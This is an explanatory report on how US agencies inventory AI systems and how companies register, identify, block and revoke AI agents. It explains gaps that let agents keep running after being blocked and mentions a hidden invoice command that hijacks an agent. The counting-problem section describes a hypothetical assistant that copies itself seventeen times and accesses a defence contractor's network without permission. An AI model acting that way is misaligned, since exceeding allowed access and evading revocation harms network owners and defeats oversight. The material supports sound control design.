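The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. The inventories of 15 agencies had gaps or errors. These inventories listed 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" in the field for a project's stage of development.

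For that audit, GAO checked the entries against the reporting rules but did not search for uses that agencies had left out, so an agency that reported nothing could escape notice. The Small Business Administration had told GAO that it had no uses of AI, but GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reported in May 2026 that the agency had adopted a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Agency officials explained that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

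The agency introduced a central form in 2024 and collected 21 uses on an internal list, but never published the list. By the time GAO asked why, the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decision. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, with seven entries. A bill in the US Congress would require the agency to adopt proper reporting procedures, as GAO recommended.

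The best test of coverage is an audit of the IRS, the tax agency. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), auditors took the agency's list of 126 active uses in June 2025 and looked for others in its documents and in interviews with officials. They found that the list omitted several AI tools that the criminal investigation unit had for gathering online information to build cases. It also omitted the AI, including biometric technology, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities.

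The reasons for these omissions would also apply to agents in a private company. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the inventory but did not realise that it covered AI supplied by contractors. Officials did not know that ID.me used AI, so asking them to declare their AI tools could not have revealed it. The criminal investigators also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing their methods outside law enforcement.

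The IRS had not examined thousands of contract documents, though searching them might have filled the gap. Procurement officials warned that keyword searches could miss some cases because contracts usually describe the result the agency wants, not the technology behind it. An official who had tested such searches still thought they were feasible.

The criminal investigation unit planned to add seven uses to the inventory. If those were the only omissions, the inventory covered 126 of 133 uses, or about 95%. Actual coverage may have been lower, because GAO was looking for examples and did not try to estimate the total. The figure of 126 also depends on what counts as one use. The IRS had a single entry for a tool that selects tax returns for research audits, though two other units now use it to pick returns for enforcement. GAO thought these should be separate entries because the risks might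 differ, but the IRS disagreed.

Keeping the list accurate also takes staff. In early 2025, after job cuts, the IRS stopped reviewing the quality of entries and began to accept partial ones because it considered a name and a contact person better than no entry. GAO found 62 entries with at least one problem, and more than a quarter of the listed uses did not state an expected benefit.

#### The current inventory

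OMB published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

It is hard to say how much federal use of AI grew. Government Executive put the rise at 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun to include research projects it had previously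 left out. Similarly, a company that buys better discovery software could see its count of agents rise sharply even if nobody had started a new one.

#### Which duties follow from a listing

For most uses, an agency that lists a system in the inventory only has to describe it and keep the description up to date. The agency must do more for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The requirements include testing the system before deployment, assessing its likely effects, continuing to monitor it, training operators and giving affected people a way to appeal.

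Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

The 2025 inventory lists 445 uses as high-impact, about 12% of the total. Brookings found that more than 85% of those in full operation lacked some of the required information about risk controls. An outsider can't tell from the inventory whether an agency skipped work such as testing or did it and left the field blank.

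Each agency decides whether its own uses of AI are high-impact. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. Brookings matched entries between the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A separate category in the 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under the rules but that agencies decided were not. These systems stay on the public list, but agencies no longer have to either meet the minimum requirements for them or switch them off.

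## Agent registries and what an entry can stop

A registry lists agents that people have entered, with an owner and a description, while an inventory lists agents that people have found. The US federal lists are called inventories, but agencies filled them mostly as registries are filled, by asking officials to declare their systems. A search misses agents it cannot reach, whereas a registry omits any agent that nobody entered, even one running on the company's main server. A registry can also keep an entry long after the agent has stopped.

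Vendors often use "registry" and "inventory" interchangeably. When Microsoft (2025) announced its registry, it promised a "comprehensive inventory of all agents", with shadow agents to be added soon. Administrators would be able to quarantine unsanctioned agents, which would hide them from users and stop them from connecting to other agents or company resources. But according to Microsoft's documentation for an early version, an agent appears in the registry only after somebody publishes it there. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents by November. The share of all agents that this represents is unknown, because nobody has counted the unregistered ones.

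### The list and the identities in Microsoft Agent 365

Agent 365 lists a company's agents, while Entra, Microsoft's identity service, holds the identities they use to sign in. Microsoft used to show agents in both products but merged the lists in Agent 365 after customer feedback. Entra now shows administrators only the agents that have an identity there, so they have to open Agent 365 to see the rest. Administrators need a suitable role to view the full list, but no particular licence. The company does need a licence to apply Conditional Access, the Entra feature that refuses sign-ins that break its rules.

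Some entries have no Entra identity attached. Microsoft calls these "registry-only agents" and says they are not uncommon. The company may still be setting the agent up, or the agent may use a different identity provider. The entry gives the agent's name, a registry number, the platform that created it, its skills and its logo. An administrator can read all of this, but none of it is a credential that a mail server could use to decide whether to accept a message.

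An agent can also have an identity but no registry entry. Developers create agent identities from templates called blueprints, and Microsoft warns that some older blueprints may not appear in the registry until somebody registers them. Agents based on such a blueprint could sign in to company systems while missing from a registry that is meant to be complete.

### Blocking an entry and disabling an identity

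Administrators can install or uninstall a listed agent for their users, block it, delete it, give it a new owner, or decide whether to offer it in the company's agent store. Most of these actions determine which employees can reach the agent. According to Microsoft's detailed instructions, the reach of a block depends on the tool used to build the agent. Blocking an agent built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder applies in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant and in programs such as Outlook and Teams. For an agent built in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, or in Foundry, its platform for software developers, the block affects only Copilot Chat. In its overview, Microsoft describes blocking more broadly, as preventing any user from using an agent.

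A developer might use Foundry to build an agent that answers customers on the company's website, and also offer it to colleagues in Copilot Chat. When an administrator blocks the agent, colleagues can no longer open it in the chat, but the website can still call it. The registry would then list the agent as blocked while it is still answering customers.

Disabling the agent's identity cuts off its access to systems that rely on Entra to check who is calling, at the latest when its existing credentials expire, whereas blocking the entry stops people from reaching the agent. With the identity disabled, customers on the website could still type questions, but the agent could not look up their orders if the order database accepted only Entra identities. If the developer had given the agent a separate database password, it could still look them up.

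Administrators can also delete agents, but from this part of the admin centre they can delete only those made with Agent Builder. Deletion permanently removes the entry, the agent's files and the container that stores them. Some users may still see the agent for up to 24 hours, but they cannot interact with it.

Ownership matters most when an employee leaves. An administrator can transfer an agent made with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio to a colleague, who gets the previous owner's files and full rights to edit and delete the agent. The previous owner loses all access. Microsoft also lets administrators set rules that automatically block risky agents or flag those without an owner, but a flagged agent keeps running until someone acts on the flag.

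Microsoft is adding stronger responses. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that new features would assess each agent's risk and could stop it from making changes, require a human to intervene, or shut it down. The risk ratings entered preview in November. They could let a registry entry trigger a refusal without waiting for an administrator, but only for agents that Microsoft's systems can act on.

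### Agents on other companies' platforms

Many companies also build agents with Amazon, Google, Salesforce or Databricks. A preview feature called registry sync copies those agents into Agent 365 after an administrator supplies credentials for each platform. According to Microsoft, the administrator can then take any management action that the agent's original platform supports through its API. That platform therefore determines what a Microsoft customer can do to the agent from Microsoft's registry.

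The permissions that each connection needs suggest what a registry can do to an agent on another platform. For Google's Vertex AI, a custom role must be able to list agents, read their details and delete them. Amazon Bedrock requires a longer list of permissions, including running and deleting an agent. Neither list includes permission to pause or disable one. If the connection uses only these permissions, an administrator who suspects a Google agent of leaking data can view its details or delete it, but must use Google's own console for any measure short of deletion.

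If these credentials were stolen, the thief could use the Amazon key to delete the company's agents. The copied list can also be out of date because, in the documented version, an administrator has to start each sync manually. A new agent on Amazon's platform may not appear in Agent 365 until the next sync. Scheduled syncs are planned for a later release.

In November, Microsoft announced that agents from connected platforms would automatically receive an Entra identity. The list of connected platforms had grown to eleven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, SAP and ServiceNow, and Microsoft expected to finish adding them in December. For some platforms, a new login method also removes the need to store long-lived keys. The feature is in preview, and its capabilities vary by platform.

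A synced entry's new identity lets a company revoke the agent's access through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, which wasn't possible before. This works only for systems that check Entra identities. An agent on Amazon's platform that uses Amazon credentials to read files in Amazon storage could still read them after the company revoked its access in Entra.

### Agents found on employees' computers

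Microsoft keeps separate lists of agents that it detects but nobody has registered. Of the seven shadow agents on its August list, Microsoft could block only OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices that a company manages through Intune, Microsoft's device-management software. Administrators need another Microsoft product, Global Secure Access, to see how much data an agent has sent and how many internet addresses it has contacted.

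An earlier version of the list covered only OpenClaw. When an administrator blocks OpenClaw, Intune creates a policy and sends it to every managed Windows device. According to Microsoft, this can take 15 minutes to 8 hours, depending on the company's Intune setup. An agent that is already leaking files could finish before the policy arrives.

By November there was a second list, for coding tools that developers deliberately choose. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) reproduces a table of 23 products, not the 40 in its title. Administrators could detect all 23 and block seven of them.

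| List | Can detect and block | Can only detect |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow agents, August 2026 | OpenClaw | ChatGPT Desktop, Claude Desktop, Ollama Desktop, Poe Desktop, OpenCode, Claw/ZeroClaw |
| Local agents, November 2026 | Gemini CLI; the Claude Code, Cline, Codex, Gemini Code Assist, GitHub Copilot and Roo Code extensions for the VS Code editor | Claude Code, Codex CLI and Desktop, GitHub Copilot CLI and App, Cursor, Windsurf, Devin Desktop, Warp, Junie CLI, Microsoft Scout, two Kiro products, three Antigravity products |

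Some of these blocks would be easy to get around. A company can block the VS Code extensions for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, but not the versions that run in a terminal. An employee whose extension stops working can open a terminal and carry on with much the same agent.

Detection has grown faster than blocking. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) reports coverage of more than 50 agents and tool servers on Windows and macOS, up from about 20 types of agent earlier in the year. A related protection feature, still in preview and only for Windows, inspects prompts and tool requests for malicious instructions, such as a command hidden in a web page, and can stop the agent before it acts on them. This helps against an attacker who hijacks an agent, but it doesn't block an agent because an organization hasn't approved it.

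#### Cutting off the device instead

Since November, companies have had an indirect way to act on some products that they could previously only detect. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes a preview feature that checks managed Windows devices for a forbidden program. An administrator looks up the program's installation code and adds it to a policy. Intune then marks any device with that program as non-compliant. If the administrator has set Conditional Access to require compliant devices, it refuses the device access to protected company resources. The employee gets access back by uninstalling the program and passing a new check.

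The policy applies to the whole device, even when the agent is not running. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* points out that an employee who installs an AI program out of curiosity could suddenly lose access to email, files and Teams. The agent can still run and use any files already on the laptop.

This method works for ordinary desktop programs, and KBY Technologies cites a walkthrough that uses it against ChatGPT Desktop, which the August table marked as impossible to block. It does not cover editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, which developers use to install many command-line tools. It also needs a list of programs that Intune collects only if an administrator has turned that on. A company could combine this policy with the blocks for VS Code extensions and still be unable to block an agent installed as a command-line package.

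Microsoft offers the Windows containers mentioned earlier for agents that a company wants to allow within limits. An administrator sets which folders and network connections a container may use, and Windows refuses any request for more. Windows checks these limits when an agent asks it to create a container, so they apply only to agents built to use one. The first agents covered are GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI.

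Importing a detection into another product doesn't give that product the ability to block the agent. Rencore, which sells governance software, imports Microsoft's shadow-agent detections and can flag them under a policy, but its documentation lists no available actions for these agents.

### AWS Agent Registry

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, designed its company registry mainly to help teams find and reuse each other's work. AWS (2026) released it for general use on 31 August as a private catalogue of agents, tools and skills. An executive at Southwest Airlines said in AWS's preview announcement, quoted by InfoQ (2026), that the registry addresses a "critical discoverability challenge" and spares teams from rebuilding existing capabilities.

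An administrator creates a registry and decides who may use it. According to AWS, a publisher then submits a record, a curator approves or rejects it, and other staff can search for it. An agent's record contains an agent card, a machine-readable description of what the agent can do and how to contact it. AWS (2026) also lists automatic detection among the release version's functions, so the registry does not have to rely only on what publishers submit.

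AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes an automatic check that each card follows the required format. This check can catch a missing field but not a false statement, such as a card that presents an agent as read-only when it can delete files. The curator is supposed to catch such problems, but administrators can turn on automatic approval for development environments.

In the April preview, any change to a record returned it to draft status, so the publisher had to seek approval again. This prevents a publisher from getting a harmless description approved and then rewriting it without further review, but a developer can still change the agent itself and leave the description alone. A team that updates its agent every week has a reason to leave the description outdated, since keeping it accurate would require fresh approval each time.

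According to AWS, builders can no longer find a record after a curator deprecates it. But a builder who saved the agent's address before then may still be able to call it. To stop the agent, somebody has to shut it down where it runs or withdraw its credentials, and AWS handles both through separate products. Like deprecation, Microsoft's block on a Foundry agent removes one way of finding or opening the agent but leaves it running.

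### Directories through which agents find each other

AWS took its agent card from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents built by different companies could work together. The Linux Foundation now oversees the protocol. Outside a company registry, the agent's operator writes the card and usually puts it at a standard address on its own website. The card lists the agent's name, web address and skills, and the kind of login it requires. The operator can sign the card so that readers can detect tampering, but no central body approves it.

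Under A2A, an agent needs a card for other agents to find it, but it can contact them without one. For example, a travel-booking agent would publish a card, but a personal assistant could send it a booking without having one. The agents that a service might most want to refuse are those that send it requests, and they may have no card.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Its official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists these servers, not agents. Publishers enter a server's name, description, version, and download location or web address. The registry checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name. It leaves security scans to the sites that host the code and to other catalogues that reuse the list. The maintainers can remove a malicious entry, but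 an agent can still connect to any server whose address it has.

AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, spreads its directory over many computers so that no single company runs it. Publishers describe their agents in a shared format and can sign the records. The directory calculates each record's identifier from the record's contents, so changing a record changes its identifier. Readers can use this to check that they have the original description, but not that the description is true.

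The Agent Name Service, a design that security researchers proposed in 2025, resembles the system that translates website names into network addresses. A registration authority checks an applicant before the agent receives a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to a cryptographic key. Anyone dealing with the agent can then verify that it holds the key, and the authority can revoke the certificate if the agent misbehaves. A website could choose to admit only agents with valid certificates, but an agent without one can still use any website that doesn't.

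| Registry or directory | What an entry contains | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens to an unlisted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Name, platform, skills; often an owner and an Entra identity | Agent's maker, administrator or automatic sync | Administrator, for agents submitted to the company store | Absent from the company store; can run elsewhere |
| AWS Agent Registry | Agent card | Publisher | Automatic format check; curator, unless approval is automatic | Colleagues cannot find it by searching; can still run |
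| A2A agent card on a website | Name, address, skills, login method | Agent's operator | No central body; readers can check a signature | Harder to find; can still send requests |
| MCP registry | Tool server's name, version and location | Server's publisher | Registry checks the publisher's right to the name | Agents are not listed; unlisted servers still work |
| AGNTCY directory | Description in a shared format | Publisher | Readers can check the identifier and any signature | Harder to find; can still run |
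| Agent Name Service | Name, address, certificate | Applicant | Registration authority | Refused only by services that require a certificate |

### What turns an entry into a control

An entry can stop an action only if the entry contains something an enforcement point can recognise. Names, skills and descriptions help a person decide whether to trust an agent, but an agent can send an email without presenting any of them. An Entra identity is more useful because the agent has to present it when it signs in. Similarly, Intune can look for a program's installation code on a managed laptop.

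The registry also needs a connection to the system that blocks agents. In August, Microsoft's entries for OpenClaw and Claude Desktop had the same fields, such as the number of devices running each program, but only the OpenClaw entry came with an Intune policy that could stop the program. An administrator could use the Claude Desktop entry to find the devices running it, but then had to use another tool to stop it or ask people to remove it.

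An owner's name in a registry entry can be very useful for stopping an agent. If an agent begins sending duplicate invoices at night, a phone call to its owner may end the problem within minutes. But the call works only if the owner answers and agrees to help, because the name gives the caller no control over the agent.

Even a well-connected entry affects only the agent it describes. To refuse unregistered agents, a company has to make registration a condition of access. Microsoft's agent store does this on a small scale, since employees cannot get a custom agent there until an administrator has published it. To extend the condition to mail, files and databases, the company would have to configure each system to reject any agent without a registered identity. This would also block some legitimate agents, a problem Otsuka and colleagues warn about, and it would not affect other companies'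 systems.

Such a rule also requires the mail server or database to recognise that an agent is calling, which it cannot do if the agent uses an employee's login. In November, Microsoft promised controls that can restrict a risky agent on a laptop without cutting off the employee, but they work only if the agent has its own identity.

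## What an agent's identity proves

People use the word "identity" for four different claims about an agent, and a credential can support one of them without supporting the others. Suppose a program contacts an airline to move Maria's flight to Friday. The airline may want to know whether the program is an AI agent, whether it is the same agent that chose Maria's seat last week, whether Maria sent it, and whether she has allowed it to spend up to €200 on the change.

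An agent can identify itself with a label in its request, but Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that an attacker can copy a label that consists only of a system's name. Signed requests, which a later section covers, are harder to forge. An agent can also omit the label, so a missing label doesn't prove that a person sent the request.

A service can recognise a returning agent by its cryptographic key. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. A statement from an identity provider can link the agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Permission comes from a credential that lists what its holder may do, or from the service's own rules about that agent.

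### An agent in its user's session

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's account. When Maria logs in to the airline's website, the airline issues a session cookie, a piece of data that her browser sends back with every request so that she does not have to retype her password. An agent that controls the browser sends the same cookie. The airline checks the cookie, finds a valid session and treats the agent's requests as Maria's.

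The cookie shows that the request comes from Maria's account, and it carries all her permissions. The airline can't set a lower spending limit for the agent because it doesn't know an agent is involved. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes such credential sharing as common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability, particularly in financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

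An unrecognised agent can also cause harm without exceeding its user's permissions. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent receives every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but can process only text. It bases its diagnosis on the other records and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the agent as text-only, it could have flagged the video for a person to review.

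To stop her agent, Maria can log out or change her password, or the airline can end the session. The next request with the old cookie then fails, but Maria also has to log in again. If she gave the agent her password, ending the session won't keep the agent out, because it can log in again by itself.

Many agents use an API key instead, which is a fixed password for programs. NIST notes that an API key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. When several agents share a key, the service can't tell them apart, and withdrawing the key cuts them all off. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and 21.9% gave agents independent identities.

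### Delegated access with OAuth

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. It is behind the familiar screen on which an app asks to see somebody's calendar. Maria's agent could use it as follows:

1. The agent's developer registers the agent with the airline's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
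2. The agent sends Maria to that server, where she logs in and approves a specific request, such as permission to change existing bookings.
3. The server issues an access token to the agent. The token lists the approved permissions, called scopes, and an expiry time.
4. The agent sends the token with each request. The airline's booking system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action.

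An ordinary access token doesn't always show who is using Maria's permission. Otsuka and colleagues describe a fix from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login. In this "on-behalf-of" method, the agent exchanges Maria's token and its own credential for a new token, in which the "sub" entry identifies Maria and the "act" (for "actor") entry identifies the agent. The booking system can then record that Maria's agent made the change, and it can refuse the agent while still admitting Maria.

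Maria can withdraw her approval without changing her password. The authorisation server then stops renewing the agent's token, but a booking system that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the current token until it expires. If Maria withdraws her approval ten minutes after a one-hour token is issued, the agent can keep using it for another fifty minutes.

For revocation to take effect before the token expires, the relying service, here the booking system, has to use one of two methods. It can check every token with the authorisation server, which adds a step to each request. Or it can subscribe to notices under the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), which the server sends as soon as it withdraws access.

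Scopes are often broader than the user intends, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the email to Alice. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details such as a recipient or a spending limit. The mail service or airline still has to read and apply those details.

OAuth also works best with only one agent. Suppose Maria's agent passes the hotel booking to a hotel agent, which asks a payment agent to pay. The bank should be able to confirm that Maria approved the payment, and no agent should pass on more permissions than it received. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for proving such a chain of delegation. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so the bank may not be able to tell whether "settle hotel bills" is narrower than "arrange travel".

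### An agent with its own identity

A company can also give an agent an identity that doesn't depend on any user's login. SPIFFE is a framework for identifying running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Suppose a company runs an invoice agent on its own servers. An administrator first records the conditions a program must meet to use the name "invoice-agent", such as running from a particular container image under a particular service account. When the agent starts, it requests a credential from the SPIRE software on its machine. SPIRE inspects the program and, if it meets the conditions, issues a short-lived certificate in that name.

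The agent presents the certificate to the company's payment database. The database checks that the company's identity authority signed it and that it has not expired. The certificate contains a name but no permissions, so the database then looks up what the agent may do. The certificate also doesn't identify the employee who asked for a payment. To trace payments to people, the company also needs a delegated token or a record of each agent's owner. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block uses SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

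To revoke the identity, the administrator deletes the record, and SPIRE stops issuing certificates to the agent. The last certificate still works until it expires. If the agent renews its certificate only at expiry and the administrator acts at a random moment, half the lifetime remains on average. An agent that sends ten requests a second could make about 18,000 more requests with a one-hour certificate, or about 1,500 with a five-minute one.

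Short lifetimes also limit how long a stolen token can be used. DPoP, an OAuth extension, ties the token to a private key. The agent has to sign every request with that key, so someone who copies only the token from a log cannot use it.

Another option is to store credentials in a token vault and give the agent only a reference to each one. The vault either makes the outside call itself or returns a short-lived token for that call. If the vault makes the calls, the company can stop them at once by cancelling the reference. The vault is then an enforcement point, provided the agent has no other credential for the same service.

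| | User's own session | Delegated access with OAuth | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | Not shown | Shown if the token identifies the agent | Shown if the issuer registered the name for an agent |
| Is it the same agent as before? | Not shown | Same registered agent, perhaps altered | Same registered name, perhaps altered |
| Who is its principal? | The user, who appears to be acting directly | The user | The organisation; a person only with further records |
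| What may it do? | Anything the user may do | What the user approved | What each service allows that name |
| Who issues the credential? | The service, when the user logs in | The authorisation server, after the user approves | The organisation's identity authority, after inspecting the program |
| Who checks it? | The relying service | The relying service | The relying service |
| When does revocation take effect? | At the next request, for the user too | At expiry, or sooner if the service asks or receives a notice | When the last certificate expires |

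### The binding problem

A valid signature proves that whoever made it had the private key. It doesn't show which model, instructions or code produced the request. If the invoice agent's developer replaces its model and rewrites its instructions but keeps the same key, the payment database can't detect those changes from the signature. If a supplier hides a command in an invoice that makes the agent pay the wrong account, the agent's signature on that request will still be valid. An employee who copied the key could also sign requests without using the agent.

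Chan and colleagues describe one version of this problem, instance spoofing, in which an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. A signature on the ID doesn't prevent this, because the ID is authentic. They suggest binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, much as the C2PA standard binds a record of origin to a piece of content. The relying service then has to trust whoever does the binding, usually the company that runs the agent.

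Attestation, such as SPIRE's inspection, supplies evidence about the software behind a key. If the administrator's conditions include the container image's digest (a short code computed from its contents), a program from an altered image gets no certificate. But the agent may load its instructions from elsewhere after it starts, and it may call a model on another company's servers. The instructions and the model can both change without affecting the digest.

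Hardware attestation is harder for the machine's owner to fake. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory, which even the owner cannot read. It can sign a statement of which code it has loaded, and a remote service can compare this with the code it expects. The statement can also cover the model if the model runs inside the protected area. If the agent calls a commercial model, its provider would have to supply its own statement.

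An outside service can use this evidence only if it knows which code to expect and has a reason to trust that code. Attestation doesn't prevent the fraud with the hidden command, since the program that reads the invoice is the approved one. It also doesn't show that an agent is unique. An operator can run the same code on a hundred machines and get a valid statement from each.

Some researchers would tie the identity to the model. Otsuka and colleagues describe one framework in which an agent's identity document includes a code computed from the model's parameters and software version, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. The developer could no longer replace the model unnoticed, but a routine update would also turn the invoice agent into a new agent with no history.

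### The counting problem

Whether an updated agent is still the same agent is part of a wider problem described in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026). In the paper's opening example, a user lets a household assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

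Whoever issues the credentials must decide whether all eighteen agents share one or each gets its own. If they share one, a relying service can't tell from the credential which agent made a request, and revoking it stops them all, including any that are doing harmless work. If each has its own, the service can single out the agent that misbehaved, but the other seventeen may be pursuing the same plan and can continue without it.

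Arbel and colleagues describe other difficulties. Agents built on different companies' models can work together so closely that dividing them by model makes little sense. Some agents last only for one small task, while others run for years as their owners replace the model, instructions and memory. A copy may include only the model, or the agent's instructions and entire history as well, and it is unclear which copy should keep the old identity. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by inspecting a model's parameters, because researchers understand too little of what the parameters mean.

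How much this matters depends on what the identity is for. Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects an agent's action to a human principal, from thick identity, which separates agents from one another as actors with stable goals of their own. They want thick identity because they expect the law to need to penalize agents themselves when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

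Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show how penalties for AI agents would fail if the law drew the lines between agents wrongly. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter either. Arbel and colleagues' remedy is a new kind of legal entity that AI agents run and identifiable people own, which a later section discusses.

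To decide whether to accept a payment request, the database only needs to check which organisation is responsible for it and what that organisation has allowed. The number of agents involved makes little difference if all their credentials trace back to the same organisation.

The counting problem is more serious for a service that relies on an agent's reputation. Six months of good behaviour is weak evidence about an agent whose operator changed the model yesterday. Banning one agent also achieves little if its operator can start an identical copy under a new name within seconds.

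### Two proposals for agent credentials

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues address the counting problem with a convention that gives an ID to each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with an AI system. The company that runs the system assigns an ID with one part for the system and another for the instance. A new chat gets a new instance ID, while a reopened chat keeps its old one. If the user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets its own ID and a link to the original. An agent assembled from several instances gets a new ID with links to theirs. The system gets a new ID when its model is trained further.

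Users can evade these links, for example by copying the inputs from an old conversation into a new one. The company may also fail to notice when a user's own program combines two instances.

An agent's ID can link to safety documentation and past incidents. If an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several discussion forums, each forum can withdraw the agent's API token, but the agent can move on to other forums. With an ID, the forums can all report the same agent to the company that runs it, and the company can shut it down. Chan and colleagues admit that the company might not respond. In another of their scenarios, police use linked IDs to trace a set of scam calls to one user, but Chan and colleagues accept that the only advantage over tracing internet addresses might be speed.

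South and colleagues concentrate on who sent the agent and what it may do. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token, which an identity provider such as Google issues, is the same kind that people use for everyday logins.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent, which the user has registered with the provider.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions. It should also include conditions such as an expiry time or an address where services can check for revocation.

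A relying service checks that the three belong together before it grants access. An AI company could register each new agent automatically, so its users would not have to.

Users could state limits in ordinary language, such as letting an agent access one project's folders but not financial records. A language model would turn these into formal rules for the user to approve. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may get the rules wrong and that the user may miss the mistake. The identity provider could also track which services each agent visits. An outside service may have to enforce the rules that apply to it, and South and colleagues call its reliability a critical point of failure.

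Neither design compels people who run their own agents to take part. South and colleagues think self-hosted agents could use the tokens they propose. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to such agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Either way, the operator has to choose to get a credential, and could then lend it to somebody else's agent.

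### The state of the standards

Standards bodies are mostly extending existing login and access tools to agents. In an April review of the field, Otsuka and colleagues judged that methods for checking a caller's identity were the most mature. Existing standards partly covered simple delegation but not long chains of agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's technical standards. One of its working groups, WIMSE, deals with the identity of programs that run across several systems. AIMS, a draft submitted to the group, combines SPIFFE with OAuth and would link each agent to its owner. In April, the draft's security section still read "TODO Security". Transaction Tokens, another specification in progress, would carry the original permission along a chain of services and help ensure that the permission narrows at each step.

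The OpenID Foundation maintains CAEP and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. It has also standardised CIBA, a method for getting approval from a user who isn't at a browser. The agent sends a request to the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the user's phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with the number of requests agents would make, and NIST warns that users who see too many prompts will approve them without thinking. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity, attestation and delegation chain, but it is one author's work and not a foundation standard.

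NIST has not yet published finished guidance on agent identity. In February, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to handle delegation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November talk about a planned project to demonstrate the methods. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" means "super intelligence"), the NCCoE still invites comments and leaves open what form the results will take.

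In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke them, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. In October, Booth and colleagues (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that government agencies lacked a unified way to establish agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

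Booth and colleagues limited the first NIST project to uses inside organisations, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

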